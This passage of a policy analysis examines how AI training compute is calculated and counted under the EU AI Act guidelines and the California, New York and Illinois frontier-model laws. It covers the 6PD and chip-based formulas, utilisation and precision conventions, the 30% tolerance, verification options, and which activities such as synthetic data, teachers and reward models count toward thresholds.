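The formula omits attention, in which a language model compares each token with the earlier ones in the same text. These comparisons use no parameters, so P doesn't reflect them, and they take more work in longer texts. Suppose the model represents each token by a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is called the model's width. A standard layer then has about 12*d*² parameters and performs 24*d*² operations per token in the forward pass. In a text of *n* tokens, the model compares each token with *n*/2 earlier ones on average. Each comparison takes about 2*d* operations, and combining the results takes another 2*d* per earlier token, for a total of 2*nd*. Attention therefore adds a fraction *n*/(12*d*) to the formula's total. The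 backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass for both amounts, so the fraction stays the same.

The attention computation that 6PD omits is usually small. Erben and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of its training on texts of 131,000. 6PD gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. With Llama's width of 16,384, attention adds 4% for the shorter texts and 67% for the longer ones, or about 7% overall, which is consistent with the gap between the two totals. But if a model with a width of 4,096 trained only on texts of 131,000 tokens, attention would take 2.7 times as much computation as everything 6PD counts, and 6PD would give little more than a quarter of the true total.

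The Commission tried to exclude such cases with a footnote that allows the formula only if P is much greater than a twelfth of the text's length in tokens. The derivation above shows that the footnote should compare the model's width, rather than P, with that twelfth. A model with a billion parameters meets the condition for any text much shorter than 12 billion tokens, so the footnote excludes practically nothing. The same wording appears in the November 2025 version, whose Slovak text is the European Commission's *Usmernenia Komisie o rozsahu povinností poskytovateľov modelov AI na všeobecné účely* (2025).

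Some models also use their parameters more or less than once per token. A mixture of experts such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaves most of its parameters idle for each token. Many image models apply the same parameters to each part of a picture in turn, so the work depends on the size of the picture as well as on P. For models like these, the annex falls back on a more general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of operations in one full pass. This is always correct, but both the developer and anyone checking the result need to know the model's design in detail.

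### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based formula is:

C = N · L · H · U

- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in operations per second.
- U is the utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips achieved on average.

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds up the results. If the chips are of different types, H is a weighted average of their peak speeds.

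Developers know N and L well, because they pay for every hour. H comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on the numeric precision. U is harder to estimate. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, since chips often have to wait for data to arrive from memory or for another calculation to finish. Although a chip failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, these breakdowns lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

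Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model was trained for 6 million seconds, or about ten weeks, on 4,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 2.4 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, they performed 9.6 × 10^24, the same as in the other calculation.

This agreement is weak evidence that the result is correct. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by measuring how many tokens the run processes per second, multiplying by 6P and dividing by the combined peak speed of all the chips. A developer who then multiplies by N, L and H undoes the division and gets back 6PD, along with any mistake in it. Comparing the two methods can reveal such a mistake only if the utilisation is measured independently, for example by counters on the chips that record the operations they perform.

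### One run, four totals

The two formulas can also give very different results for this run, even if nobody misreads an instrument:

| Calculation | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD, or chips at 40% utilisation | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Chips at 53% utilisation, including recomputation | 1.28 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Chips at 40% utilisation, with the peak speed quoted "with sparsity" | 1.92 × 10^25 | Yes |
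| A multiplication and its addition counted as one operation | 4.8 × 10^24 | No |

Recomputation saves memory on the chips. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing all of them takes up a lot of space, so developers often discard many of them and calculate them again when needed. If a developer does this for the whole model, the chips run a second forward pass for every token. That adds two operations per parameter, so the total becomes 8PD, or 1.28 × 10^25.

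The annex lists recomputation as something developers need not count, so the run's legal total is still 9.6 × 10^24. But the chips did perform the extra operations. If the developer reads the utilisation from the chips' counters, it will be 53% instead of 40%, and the hardware formula will give 1.28 × 10^25. Engineers call the 40% figure "model FLOP utilisation", which covers only the operations the model requires, and the 53% figure "hardware FLOP utilisation", which covers everything the chip did. The annex uses only the term "GPU utilisation" and doesn't define it. A developer can therefore follow the hardware formula exactly and include work that the annex excludes a page earlier.

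The doubled total in the table comes from using the peak speed on the data sheet. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip half the multiplications if half of the parameters are zero in a particular pattern, and the company advertises a peak speed that includes the skipped ones. For the H100, the advertised figure is about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, against 9.89 × 10^14 without this feature. Most training runs don't use it. A developer who takes the higher speed and keeps the utilisation at 40% will report twice as many operations as the chips performed. This can happen when the speed comes from one document and the utilisation from another. If the developer also calculated the utilisation against the higher speed, it would be 20% and the total would be correct. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on nonzero parameters, so the advertised speed is too high even for a run that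 uses the feature.

The lowest total comes from the convention about combined instructions. The six in 6PD and the peak speed of the H100 are both based on counting such an instruction as two operations. A developer whose program counts it as one will get three operations per parameter per token, and a total of 4.8 × 10^24. The program would also put utilisation at 20%, so the hardware formula would give the same total, and comparing the two methods would not reveal the problem.

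The choice of method can change the total by more than most differences between models. A developer who switches methods therefore causes tool drift, as the term is used for other thresholds. With recomputation, switching also changes what the total includes, even though the inclusion rules stay the same.

The result can depend heavily on the utilisation figure used. Thomson Reuters built a model called Thomson by training an existing open model further. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) measured utilisation on a smaller version of the model and found that it was 85% in one stage. They applied the EU's formula to each stage of the training separately and arrived at 4.6 × 10^23 operations, about 2.2 times the roughly 2.1 × 10^23 they would have got by assuming a utilisation of 30% throughout.

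If the chips, hours and peak speeds are the same in both calculations, the higher total implies an average utilisation of about 66%. That is above the top of the range that Erben and colleagues give, and 85% is far above it. The smaller model may have trained with unusual efficiency, or the measurement may have included recomputation. The measurement may instead have recorded how much of the time the chips were busy, which common monitoring programs also call "GPU utilisation". A chip can be busy all day while performing only a third of the arithmetic it is capable of. Both totals are far below 10^25, so the difference does not affect whether the run crosses that threshold. For a run twenty times as large, one calculation would give 9.2 × 10^24 and the other 4.2 × 10^24. Both would still be under the threshold, the first by 8% and the second by 58%.

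### The Commission's worked examples

The annex applies the formulas to eight unnamed models, A to H, with roughly a billion parameters each. It uses them to justify a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which the Commission will normally treat a model that produces language, images or video as a general-purpose model. The annex calculates training compute for six of the models from their design and for the other two from the chips used to train them. It doesn't use both methods on any model, so the examples can't show whether the methods agree.

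Model B, which generates images, took 200,000 chip-hours to train on NVIDIA A100s. The European Commission assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and a utilisation of 50%, and rounds the result to 10^23 operations. The exact product is 1.08 × 10^23, slightly above the threshold of 10^23. A utilisation of 46% would put it slightly below, and 20%, the bottom of the usual range, would give 4.3 × 10^22. Whether Model B meets the criterion therefore depends on the utilisation the Commission assumed.

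Model H is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. In the July version, the European Commission gave its total as 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, again assuming 50% utilization. Multiplying the figures gives 6.59 × 10^23, so the Commission had truncated the result instead of rounding it. The November version corrected the total to 6.6 × 10^23, included the 50% in the formula and fixed the same error for two other models. An error of about 1% makes no difference here, but it could for a model as close to its threshold as Inflection-2.

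The total for Model H is also surprisingly high for such a small model. For 6PD to give the same result, the model would have to have been trained on 110 trillion tokens, about three times as many as any other language model in the list. Even at 20% utilisation, it would have needed 44 trillion. This doesn't prove that the total is wrong, because the Commission gives no token count for Model H. But the chips may well have run at much less than half their peak speed, or spent part of their time on work that 6PD doesn't include. A calculation from the model's design would have shown how large the discrepancy was.

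### A 30% margin and a sharp line

The Commission tolerates an error of 30% of the reported figure, but the threshold in the AI Act has no margin. The Commission also expects developers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty.

If a run's true total is 1.2 × 10^25, a developer may report anything from 9.2 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 and still be within 30%. Two companies with identical runs could therefore report figures on opposite sides of the threshold, both in good faith. This can happen for any true total between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, so whether the duties apply in that range depends on the estimate.

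A company whose training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, the rate Erben and colleagues give for notable models between 2018 and 2024, would pass through the whole range in about five months, but one that keeps building models of about the same size could stay in it for years.

The margin also allows larger overestimates than underestimates, because it is a share of the reported figure. The example run totals 9.6 × 10^24 without recomputation and 1.28 × 10^25 with it. A developer who wrongly includes recomputation is off by 25% of the reported figure, which is within the margin. If the law did count recomputation, a developer who wrongly left it out would be off by 33% of the reported figure, which is outside the margin. Under the current guidelines, the first mistake is therefore acceptable, even though it puts a model over the threshold that should have stayed below it.

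A tolerance makes sense for errors that nobody can avoid, such as a forecast of 40% utilisation for a run that later achieves 43%. The Commission's own example is an estimate made before training is complete. After training, the developer knows the number of parameters exactly and the number of tokens very nearly, so a careful calculation from the design should be off by much less than 30%. Erben and colleagues caution that even then the result is an approximation, because the chips' software can change how many operations they perform. Still, it seems hard to defend the same margin for a finished run as for a planned one. The American rules for air monitors, which are exposed to weather and smoke, allow a slope only 10% away from the reference method.

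The 30% margin is even less adequate for differences in convention. Using the peak speed with sparsity doubles the total, and counting a combined multiplication and addition as one operation halves it. The Commission could remove these differences by specifying that H is the peak speed without sparsity, that a multiplication and an addition are two operations, and that U excludes recomputation. The factor of six in its formulas already implies the second rule, but only developers who know how the six is derived will notice.

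### Checking a reported figure

The developer supplies the compute figure that determines whether it has legal duties. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, regulators have no independent way to tell even whether a developer has disclosed all its training runs. When carmakers declared their own emissions figures, the authorities could at least compare them with laboratory measurements.

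A developer above the threshold must give the European Commission evidence of this, and every developer of a general-purpose model must keep records of the computation, training time and energy used, which the Commission can demand. Erben and colleagues recommend that the Commission require estimates by both methods and compare them. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that something is wrong, since estimates made in good faith can differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses. A tenfold test would catch a misplaced decimal point, but it would miss every discrepancy in the table above. It would also be useless if the developer had derived the utilisation from 6P, because the two estimates would then always match.

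An official would learn more by asking developers for the inputs than for two totals. The official could then apply the same conventions to every developer, using the number of active parameters, tokens, chips and hours, the length of the texts, and the tokens processed per second. Erben and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which developers supply a formula for each stage of training and link it to their documentation. But they note that companies regard a model's design and the size of its training data as trade secrets. Hardware details are usually less sensitive.

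That is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation. It is also simple, and it includes all the work done on the developer's own chips, whatever the training technique. They propose using averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip, because something breaks about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. But because the method includes all work on the chips, it is hard to exclude any of it. If a chip spends part of its time on work that the legal definition excludes, the total doesn't show how much, so the developer has to estimate that part separately or move it to other machines. Erben and colleagues therefore advised against excluding particular techniques from the definition. The Commission excluded several and still allowed the hardware-based method, so developers who use it must make corrections that the formula does not include.

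Outsiders can estimate the size of a run from hardware signals such as chip-hours or electricity use, but if they have to guess a utilisation between 20% and 60%, their highest estimate will be three times their lowest. For the example run, their estimates range from 4.8 × 10^24 to 1.44 × 10^25, so they can't tell whether it crossed the threshold.

Cloud companies could confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and they already collect much of this information for billing. The obstacle is mostly legal, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission access to such records. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for the data as proof of its own figure. This would be weaker evidence if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

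Regulators could also check a developer's reported compute against the model's test results. More compute usually makes a model better, so one that performs far better than its reported compute would suggest deserves a closer look. But better data or a more efficient design could also explain the results, so they are only a reason to ask questions. Employees are another source of information, and the AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report violations of it.

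None of these checks measures the operations directly. Researchers have proposed chips that keep logs for inspectors to read, but the technology was not available when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025. They think that until it is, officials can mainly compare a developer's documents with one another, and that to verify the figure itself, the regulator or a third party that both sides trust would need access to the hardware.

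## Which computation the laws and guidelines count

The rabbis in Eruvin decided whether the beam's own thickness counts toward the height limit before they discussed the length of a cubit. AI law needs a similar decision about which computation belongs in the total. Suppose a company makes a new model and keeps a record of all the computation it used along the way. In units of 10^24 operations, the record shows:

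- 7 for pretraining
- 2 for synthetic data, which is training text written by another model (the company keeps this text private)
- 1.5 for reinforcement learning
- 1.5 for an abandoned branch, a second version of the model that the company trained for a while and then dropped
- 0.3 for training a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts in reinforcement learning
- 20 for training the teacher, the larger model that wrote the synthetic data

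The EU's threshold is 10 in these units. The company's total is 8.5 if it counts only pretraining and reinforcement learning, probably 10.5 under the European Commission's guidelines, and 32.3 if everything counts.

### The wording of the statutes

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act bases its presumption on "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", measured in floating-point operations, but doesn't list what this includes. The Act's *Recital 111* includes activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. It doesn't mention reinforcement learning, which clearly fits the description. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the official text of 27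 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25 operations.

California, New York and Illinois share a definition that California wrote first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat this definition almost word for word. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315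 in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | Kind of operation | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Floating-point | Included, in the recital | Not mentioned | Included, in the recital |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Integer or floating-point | Included | Included | Not mentioned |
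| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | Integer or floating-point | Included | Included | Not mentioned |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Integer or floating-point | Included | Included | Not mentioned |

Chips can calculate with integers (whole numbers) or with floating-point numbers, which can also represent fractions. Read literally, the EU's threshold excludes any part of a training run that uses integers. The EU's definition of a floating-point operation, reproduced in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*, covers any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a value, and neither of the Commission's two methods for calculating training compute counts assignments. The definition also doesn't specify whether a combined multiplication and addition is one operation or two.

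The three states' laws list computation that developers must count, but they don't make clear whether the list is complete. If it is, the invented company's total is 8.5. If it is only a minimum, a regulator could argue that the company also "used" the computation behind its synthetic data to train the model. None of the three laws mentions teachers, reward models or abandoned branches either.

The definition is also unclear for a company that modifies someone else's model. Suppose a start-up spends 10^22 operations fine-tuning an open model whose original training took 1.2 × 10^26. The total includes the original run, so the result is a frontier model. But California and New York define a "frontier developer" as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of computing power, so the start-up probably has no duties there. Illinois leaves out the words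 about what the person has used, so the answer there is less certain. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

California's legislature had earlier tried a separate threshold for such cases. Under SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model only if the fine-tuning itself took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The start-up would have been far below that.

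The federal government has avoided choosing a number. The executive order of 2026 leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm adds that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If they are right, many more developers will soon need to know what the state laws count.

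### Three sets of counting rules

The European Commission's guidelines contain the most detailed rules of any government on which computation to count. They don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission adds examples of what to include and exclude, since methods change too quickly for a complete list.

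The guidelines use "training compute" in two senses. A developer counts the cumulative amount to determine whether a model poses systemic risk, but for other models counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^22 operations to update a model and another 3 × 10^22 to generate its training data. The total is 9 × 10^22 in the narrow sense, which is below the Commission's criterion of 10^23 for a general-purpose model, and 1.2 × 10^23 in the wide sense, which is above it.

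A year earlier, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, had published its own rules in an *Issue Brief*, which is much shorter and deals mainly with what to leave out. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) objected that these exclusions would let developers hide substantial parts of their work. They proposed counting everything a developer spends on a project, with two exemptions.

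| Activity | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count | Not mentioned | Count |
| Discarded samples | Count if the developer keeps others from the set | Not mentioned | Count, under the general rule |
| Training a teacher | Exclude | Not mentioned | Count |
| Training a reward model | Exclude | Not mentioned | Count, under the general rule |
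| Abandoned branches | Exclude if they only taught people something; otherwise unclear | Exclude | Count |
| Merged models | Count the training of all of them | Count all of it if the developer trains the result further | Count, under the general rule |
| Evaluations | Exclude | Not mentioned | Count, unless they serve only to reduce risks to society |
| Recomputation | Exclude | Exclude | Count |

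#### Synthetic data and discarded samples

In the guidelines' example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The computation used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to get those ten. Computation used to generate publicly available synthetic data doesn't count, since developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data.

This exemption would let the invented company lower its total from 10.5 to 8.5 by publishing its synthetic data, even though it had done the same computation. Publishing would also give the data to its competitors. Casper and colleagues exempt open resources too, partly because the computation behind them is often impossible to trace and partly because everyone already has access to them. But they suggest that regulators could still count anything the same developer released shortly before starting work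 on the model, for example in the previous six months.

The company could also pay people to write the text, which would take no computation. For this reason, Casper and colleagues recommend a separate cost threshold, so that crossing either the compute threshold or the cost threshold would trigger the duties. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's law also had cost thresholds, but their main definitions required a model to exceed both.

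Under the European guidelines, all the computation used to generate data counts if the developer keeps even one sample in a hundred, but none of it counts if the experiment fails and the developer discards all the results. The guidelines don't specify where one experiment ends and the next begins, so a company that works in small batches might call every rejected batch a failed experiment. If nine tenths of the invented company's synthetic data came from such batches, only 0.2 of its 2 units would count.

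#### Attempts in reinforcement learning

The European Commission's annex doesn't mention the attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning. These attempts seem to fall under the rule on synthetic data, because they are private text that a model generated and a developer used for training. A developer could argue that synthetic data means a finished collection of text, and that generating attempts doesn't itself update any parameters.

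If 1.2 of the invented company's 1.5 units went into attempts, excluding them would reduce its total from 10.5 to 9.3, below the threshold. Under the Commission's general rule, the attempts probably count, because the model had to make them to learn from them. Still, it would be safer to state this in the guidelines than to leave it to be inferred.

#### Abandoned branches

The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several versions and pick the one that performs best. In that case, the discarded versions are part of how the developer arrived at the final model.

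The European example of the 100 samples supports them. If a developer needs all 100 samples to find the best ten, a developer who trains five versions needs all five to find the best one. But the guidelines exempt computation that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. They don't mention a large training run that the developer dropped after comparing it with another. Counting the branch would raise the invented company's total to 12.

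Counting branches can also give identical models different totals. A company that makes a mistake and has to start again will have a higher total than a competitor that gets the same result at the first attempt. The extra computation reflects the company's effort rather than what the model can do. Casper and colleagues admit that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research that later proves useful for a model. They would require developers to justify their choices in an itemised report that auditors can check.

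#### Teachers and reward models

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher." Casper and colleagues count the compute used to train the teacher because the student's abilities depend on it. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training R1, the model V3 learned from.

The European Commission gives no reason for exempting the training of teachers. A good one would be that a company can use the same teacher for many students. Suppose the invented company uses its teacher to train ten small models, each with 0.5 units of its own. If the teacher's training counts, each small model has a total of at least 20.5 units, more than the teacher. The same 20 units would be counted ten times, and the company would have duties for ten models that may not be very capable.

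With the exemption, regulators have to rely on the teacher itself being covered. A teacher of 20 units is well above the EU's threshold, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. If the company never releases the teacher, its computation may not count toward any regulated model.

The guidelines give no reason for exempting the training of reward models either. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the general rule, because a reward model determines which behaviour reinforcement learning strengthens. The exemption covers only training, and the guidelines don't mention the computation used to run the reward model as it scores millions of attempts. In the invented case, counting the reward model's training would raise the total only from 10.5 units to 10.8.

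#### Merged models

Developers sometimes combine two trained models by averaging their parameters. The European Commission counts the computation used to train both, but doesn't explain what to do if both were made from the same base model. Suppose a developer uses 6 units of computation to train a base model, makes two versions with 1 more unit each, and averages them. The developer has used 8 units, but each version has a total of 7, and adding those totals gives 14 because it counts the base model twice. Counting it once seems more sensible, and could keep the merged model under the threshold.

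The Frontier Model Forum treats combined models as a single model if the developer then trains the result further. It treats models that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a safety filter, as separate. Its brief doesn't address plain averaging, which produces one model without any joint training. The principle proposed by Casper and colleagues gives the clearest answer for that case. It counts the compute the developer used on the project, which is 8 units.

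#### Evaluations and safety training

The European Commission doesn't count evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because purely diagnostic work doesn't make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues would count ordinary evaluations, because developers test a model, retrain it and test it again until they are satisfied, so the tests help to produce the final result. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security risks, so that developers have no reason to do less of it. Developers would have to justify each exemption, since a company might describe ordinary improvements as safety work.

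The rules also differ on training a model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues exempt it. The Commission counts any computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, which includes this training, although the recital covers only activities intended to enhance capabilities. The American states count "any" fine-tuning. Under the Commission's rule, a company with a total of 9.95 units could cross the EU's threshold by using another 0.1 to make its model safer. Few developers will be that close to the threshold, but the rule discourages those who are from doing safety training, which the law is meant to encourage.

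### One model, five totals

The possible totals for the invented model run from below the EU's threshold to more than three times as high:

| Reading | What counts | Total (10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the training run and later tuning | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 8.5 |
| EU guidelines, including the attempts | The above and private synthetic data | 10.5 |
| EU guidelines, also including the branch | The above and the abandoned branch | 12.0 |
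| Casper and colleagues, if the teacher is someone else's open model | The above and the reward model | 12.3 |
| Casper and colleagues, if the company trained the teacher | Everything | 32.3 |

The Frontier Model Forum's brief would probably give 8.5 as well, since it excludes the branch and doesn't mention the other activities. It also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Its examples all leave out minor operations, which can only lower the figure. A model with a true total of 10.4 could be counted as 9.9.

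If the company paid a competitor for access to a closed teacher, the proposal by Casper and colleagues would count the computation behind its queries, using an estimate if necessary. They don't say whether the company would also have to count a share of the teacher's training. If the company had used recomputation and repeated every forward pass during pretraining, their total would rise by about a third of 7 units, to 34.6.

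The threshold in California, New York and Illinois is 100 in these units, so the model is below it on every reading of the law. For a model ten times as large, the training run and later tuning would come to 85, and adding the synthetic data would bring the total to 105. The developer's duties would then depend on whether the states' list of what to include is complete.

The EU's 30% tolerance doesn't resolve these disagreements, because the hypothetical company knows exactly how much computation it used on synthetic data, but not whether to include it.

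### Computation that escapes the count

In a post written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that the usual measure is becoming less useful because it counts only pretraining and later training. The measure worked reasonably well when the EU was drafting the AI Act, since pretraining then made up 90 to 99% of the total. Developers have since begun to rely on other methods too.

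Part of the argument is that some computation improves a model much more than the rest. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model with extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on difficult science questions and 50% on mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth as much computation as GPT-4o's pretraining. The comparison is imperfect, because Epoch isn't certain that o1 was based on GPT-4o, and o1 also spends more computation on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides a clearer comparison. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much computation as pretraining.

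A law could give such training more weight, but nobody knows how much. The benefit of reinforcement learning may depend on how good the model and the reward model already are. Tools such as web search and coding environments also make a finished model more capable, and Epoch AI points out that no training total includes them.

Epoch describes distillation, synthetic data and reward models as escaping existing measures to varying degrees. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. At that ratio, if training the teacher took 20 units of computation, training the student would take only 0.6. DistilBERT was small by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for current models, but Meta also used distillation for the smaller Llama 4 models.

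The European Commission's exemption covers training the teacher model but doesn't mention the computation used to run it during distillation, which can be large. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student and processes every token the student learns from, running the teacher takes about 10 units of computation for every 3 used to train the student, for a total of 13. The teacher's output is private data generated for training, so the rule on synthetic data probably applies, but a developer has a strong reason to argue otherwise.

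New York's first law dealt with distillation without adding the teacher's computation to the student's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the governor signed that December, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its final training run cost more than $5 million. Regulators would have needed to know only which model was the teacher and what the run cost, though the rule applied only if the student was smaller than the teacher and had similar or equivalent capabilities. The legislature removed the rule in the 2026 amendments, which brought most of the law into line with California's. The original law could have covered a student that took 2 × 10^25 operations and $20 million to train, but that student now falls below the threshold.

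The EU counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, but the American laws don't mention it. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, and generating such data took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget. Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. Developers also use models to filter training data and, as Kimi K2's developer did, to build practice environments with tasks and scoring rules. The EU's general rule seems to include this work, although none of its examples covers it.

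Epoch AI gives no figures for reward models. It notes that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that reward models can contribute a lot to capability, but it doesn't show that training them takes enough computation to move many developers across a threshold.

The usual measure also affects outside estimates of which models reach the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's estimates include pretraining and later training but not the computation used to generate synthetic data. Its list of 33 models at or above 10^25 operations in mid-2025 therefore counts less computation than the EU's rules do. Some of the 22 models it tentatively placed below the threshold may be above it once their developers include the computation used to generate data.

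## Numeric precision and the changing chip

Once developers know which computation to include, they still have to decide whether an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers. EU and industry guidance treats the two as equal. American export controls on AI chips give the 16-bit operation twice the weight. The choice of rule can therefore change the total for an 8-bit training run by a factor of two.

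### Half the bits, twice the speed

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and take less time to fetch from memory, so a chip can process more of them per second. An NVIDIA H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits.

The 10^26-operation threshold in California, New York and Illinois therefore corresponds to different amounts of chip time depending on numeric precision. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour at 16 bits, so reaching the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 35 million at 8 bits. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 29 days at 16 bits and 15 days at 8 bits. The real reduction is usually smaller, because developers keep the calculations most sensitive to rounding at 16 or 32 bits.

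Anyone who estimates training compute from chip-hours has to know the precision too. In its Model H example, the European Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, which is the H100's 16-bit speed, but the example doesn't give the precision of the training run. If the developer trained at 8 bits with the same utilisation, the total would be 1.3 × 10^24 operations instead of 6.6 × 10^23.

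### Equal counting and bit-weighting

Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same and extends it to integers. It argues that the total number of operations is the main driver of a model's capabilities, but offers no data for this. The three American state laws don't mention precision, so every operation presumably counts equally under them too.

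Export controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US agency that runs export controls, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of combined multiply-and-add instructions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the bureau counts each instruction as two operations. TPP is thus the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits. For the H100, TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits. The small difference comes from rounding.

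This definition settles several points that the Commission left open for training compute. It specifies how to count a combined instruction and uses the chip's speed without sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some multiplications. If the two numbers in a multiplication have different lengths, the longer one counts. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts. The bureau uses the highest speed listed in the manufacturer's documents, so two officials with the same documents should get the same TPP.

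A legislature could weight training compute in the same way, by multiplying each operation by its bit length before adding it to the total. A threshold of 10^26 operations at 16 bits would become 1.6 × 10^27. A developer could perform 2 × 10^26 operations at 8 bits before reaching it, or 4 × 10^26 at 4 bits. On H100s, reaching the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours at either 16 or 8 bits.

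Bit-weighting would make the total easier to check, because an official could estimate it from a cloud company's rental records and a guess at utilisation, even though the records may not show the precision. The cost of reaching the threshold would also stay the same when developers switch to shorter numbers. Under equal counting, that cost falls, which weakens one argument for a high threshold, that it would spare universities and small firms.

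However, the laws don't specify a reference precision, so someone would have to choose one. 16 bits is only a reasonable guess at what the drafters had in mind. With a reference of 8 bits, the weighted threshold would be 8 × 10^26, half of what it is with 16.

### Which count follows capability?

The choice between the rules depends largely on how much worse a model gets when its developer trains it with shorter numbers. The earlier example was a model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens of training data. If its developer switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, the developer could train the same model in half the time, or use twice as much data in the same time.

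| Training run | Operations | Operations × bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, 8 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.54 × 10^26 |
| 8 bits, 8 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 bits, 16 trillion tokens | 1.92 × 10^25 | 1.54 × 10^26 |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations becomes 1.6 × 10^26 when each operation is weighted by 16 bits. Only the run with 16 trillion tokens exceeds the threshold under equal counting, and none of the three runs does under bit-weighting. Equal counting is the better guide to capability if the two models trained on 8 trillion tokens turn out about equally capable, while bit-weighting is better if the model trained on 16 trillion tokens is no more capable than the one trained at 16 bits.

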